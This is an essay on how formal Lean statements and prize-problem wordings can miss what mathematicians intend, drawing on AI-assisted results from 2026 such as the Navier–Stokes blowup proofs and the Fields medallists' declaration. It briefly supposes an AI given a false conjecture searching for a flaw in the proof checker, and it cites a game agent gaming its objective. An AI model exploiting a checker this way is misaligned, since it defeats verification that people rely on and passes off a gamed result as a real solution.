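Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Xena's post gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

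That mistake is fairly harmless, because a sound checker will reject any attempted proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone writes that for any positive a, b and c, the equation fails for some exponent n ≥ 3, when they meant every exponent. This has a very short proof. If the equation holds for n = 3, then c is larger than both a and b, so

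c⁴ = c × c³ = c × a³ + c × b³ > a⁴ + b⁴

and the equation fails for n = 4. Lean would accept this argument, but it wouldn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

Many statements are much harder to read than Fermat's. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement alone needs about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code had proved it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes, such as leaving a group off the list, which would make the statement false and the proof fail. But if a definition were loose enough to cover groups that don't belong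 on the list, the statement would be weaker than the real theorem and might still have a proof.

OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers in October, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of those cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, but someone who knew only that a paper came with a checked proof could easily assume that it did.

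There was much less doubt about the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. People had written it for Mathlib, Lean's main library, before anyone had a proof, so they could not have adjusted it to make the proof easier. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes that project, which also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. Proving that theorem would have been difficult if the basic definitions had been badly wrong. Experts had also vetted the statement. After Alpöge released his proof, volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two programs to confirm that his theorem matched it exactly.

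### The fluid problem as worded and as meant

A problem can also miss the point before anyone translates it into Lean. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid flows:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity, and f is an external force such as gravity. A second equation, ∇·u = 0, means that the fluid is incompressible. The prize problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its velocity becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. Real fluids can't do this, so a blowup would show that the equations sometimes fail to describe them.

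OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that blowup is possible, using a carefully constructed force f. The official wording, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, allows this as option C, so OpenAI solved the problem as worded. But Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts were thinking of the case without a force (f = 0) and wanted to know whether a fluid could blow up on its own.

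Three mathematicians soon proved that the blowup disappears if the force is removed, and that OpenAI's method cannot be extended to the case without a force. The mathematician Luis Silvestre concluded that the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem was settled but the most important problem was not. Diego Córdoba, who had helped to develop the approach with a force, replied that including one makes sense because every known fluid is subject to some force. That is a fair defence of the wording, but the force in the proof is unlike anything in nature.

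In this case, people's unsuccessful attempts contained information that the official problem lacked. Luis Martínez-Zoroa, Córdoba's collaborator, told Howlett that most other groups were working specifically on the case without a force. An observer could have inferred from those groups' attempts that they wanted that case solved. But an observer who studied only the approach that came closest to a solution would have concluded the opposite, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa added a force. The most nearly successful attempt can be a poor guide to what most people want, because it may address an easier version of the problem.

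On 20 November, about ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof of blowup without a force, also with a great deal of help from AI. Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof follows one of the routes experts had expected. A computer finds an approximate solution that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution exists nearby. The proof comes with a Lean formalization. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that the key numerical calculation was still unpublished the next day, so outsiders could not yet repeat that part.

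### Attempts to prove something false

Most mathematicians would rather find out whether a conjecture is true, even when people have spent decades trying to prove it and appear to want a proof. If the conjecture is false, no proof exists, and an AI system with the goal "prove this" would either search forever or look for a flaw in the proof checker.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported that month. Four points, for example, can form five such pairs if they make two equilateral triangles with a shared side. Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points, n, the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, eventually staying below n to the power 1 + δ for any positive number δ, however small. Disproving this takes an endless series of larger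 and larger arrangements, with a proof that they contain enough pairs, so a single drawing is not enough. Nine outside mathematicians verified the model's proof.

By July, mathematicians also had a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the AI model Fable. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or squeezes space near each point. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map's determinant is a constant other than zero, another polynomial map reverses it. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) reverses it. The counterexample shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Mathematicians can check it by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place, since no map can reverse that. Terence Tao noted in July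 that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force.

Past attempts would have given an observer little evidence about which goal mathematicians had. In an invented example, people who only want a proof always try to prove the conjecture. People who want to know the truth are so confident in it that 95% of their attempts are also attempts to prove it. After 20 such attempts, with nobody looking for a counterexample, the odds favour the narrower goal by only

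1 / 0.95²⁰ ≈ 2.8

to 1. A single serious search for a counterexample would be much more informative, because someone who only wanted a proof would have no reason to make one.

A carefully written problem can state the wider goal directly. The Clay Institute offers its Navier–Stokes prize for a proof either that flows stay smooth or that they can blow up. But each additional way to win must also be worded carefully, and one of the options for proving blowup allowed the external force.

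### Whether a solution was what mathematicians wanted

A few days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners objected to the AI companies' race to solve famous problems. Tao (2026) published their declaration, which he also signed, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and that producing results faster and faster could damage the field.

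In effect, they think the companies have made the same mistake as the game-playing program that learned to run to the end of the level instead of looking for the coin. When people solved famous problems, they generally needed new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years explaining and simplifying. Since solutions and understanding usually came together, people seldom had to say which mattered more. An AI system can now produce a solution that nobody understands. The table shows how far people had got with the three results that Tao announced on 20 November.

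| Result | Formal proof | Account that people can read |
|---|---|---|
| Blowup without a force in a frictionless fluid | Yes | Yes |
| Blowup without a force in a viscous fluid | Yes | General strategy clear, but needs a proper write-up |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | Yes | None yet |

Two days later, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide to the Riemann proof, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the original hypothesis to thirteen other statements but does not fully prove any of them, so it is far from a complete explanation. A shorter formal proof of 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November. Reading it at one line a second would take less than three days. AI may therefore help people understand its proofs, although understanding a proof may take much longer than reading it.

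The declaration also points out that mathematicians often give students problems mainly to develop their skills. A helper that saw a student failing at such a problem and solved it for her, as the toddlers finished the adult's tasks, would achieve her apparent goal but defeat her teacher's purpose.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who did not sign, has a good example of what a failed attempt can teach. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, as Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls. He began with the cubes and looked at the differences between them:

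0, 1, 8, 27, 64
1, 7, 19, 37
6, 12, 18
6, 6

The last row is constant, and its value is 3 × 2 × 1. Gowers discovered that the same thing happens with higher powers. This didn't prove the theorem, but he later understood the subject much better because he had found the pattern himself. An observer would have correctly concluded that the boy wanted a proof, but couldn't have inferred the main benefit from his attempt, because he wasn't aiming for it.

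Gowers agrees with the declaration that mathematics faces a crisis, but not that all mathematicians have the same primary goal. Some mainly want to solve problems and seek understanding because it helps them do so, while others work on problems to gain understanding. He thinks this variety has been good for the field, and does not want to tell many of his colleagues, or himself, that they have the wrong attitude.

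Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains sharper criticism. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, and no one person can fully absorb the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups. He sees formally verified AI proofs as adding to what mathematicians can use. This reasonably answers the complaint that nobody can follow a proof, but it doesn't really address the worry that people will stop developing the skills to understand new ones.

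M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but points out that its institutions have long rewarded something else. Departments count papers and citations, and journals compete for results. An AI system that inferred mathematicians' goals from whom they hire and what they publish could reasonably conclude that they mainly want theorems. As with the losing chess player, their behaviour alone can't show whether those rewards reflect what they want or are a mistake in how they pursue it. The declaration, which more than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September, is evidence that the rewards are a mistake. But if Gowers is right, any single goal inferred for the whole profession would be wrong about many of its members.
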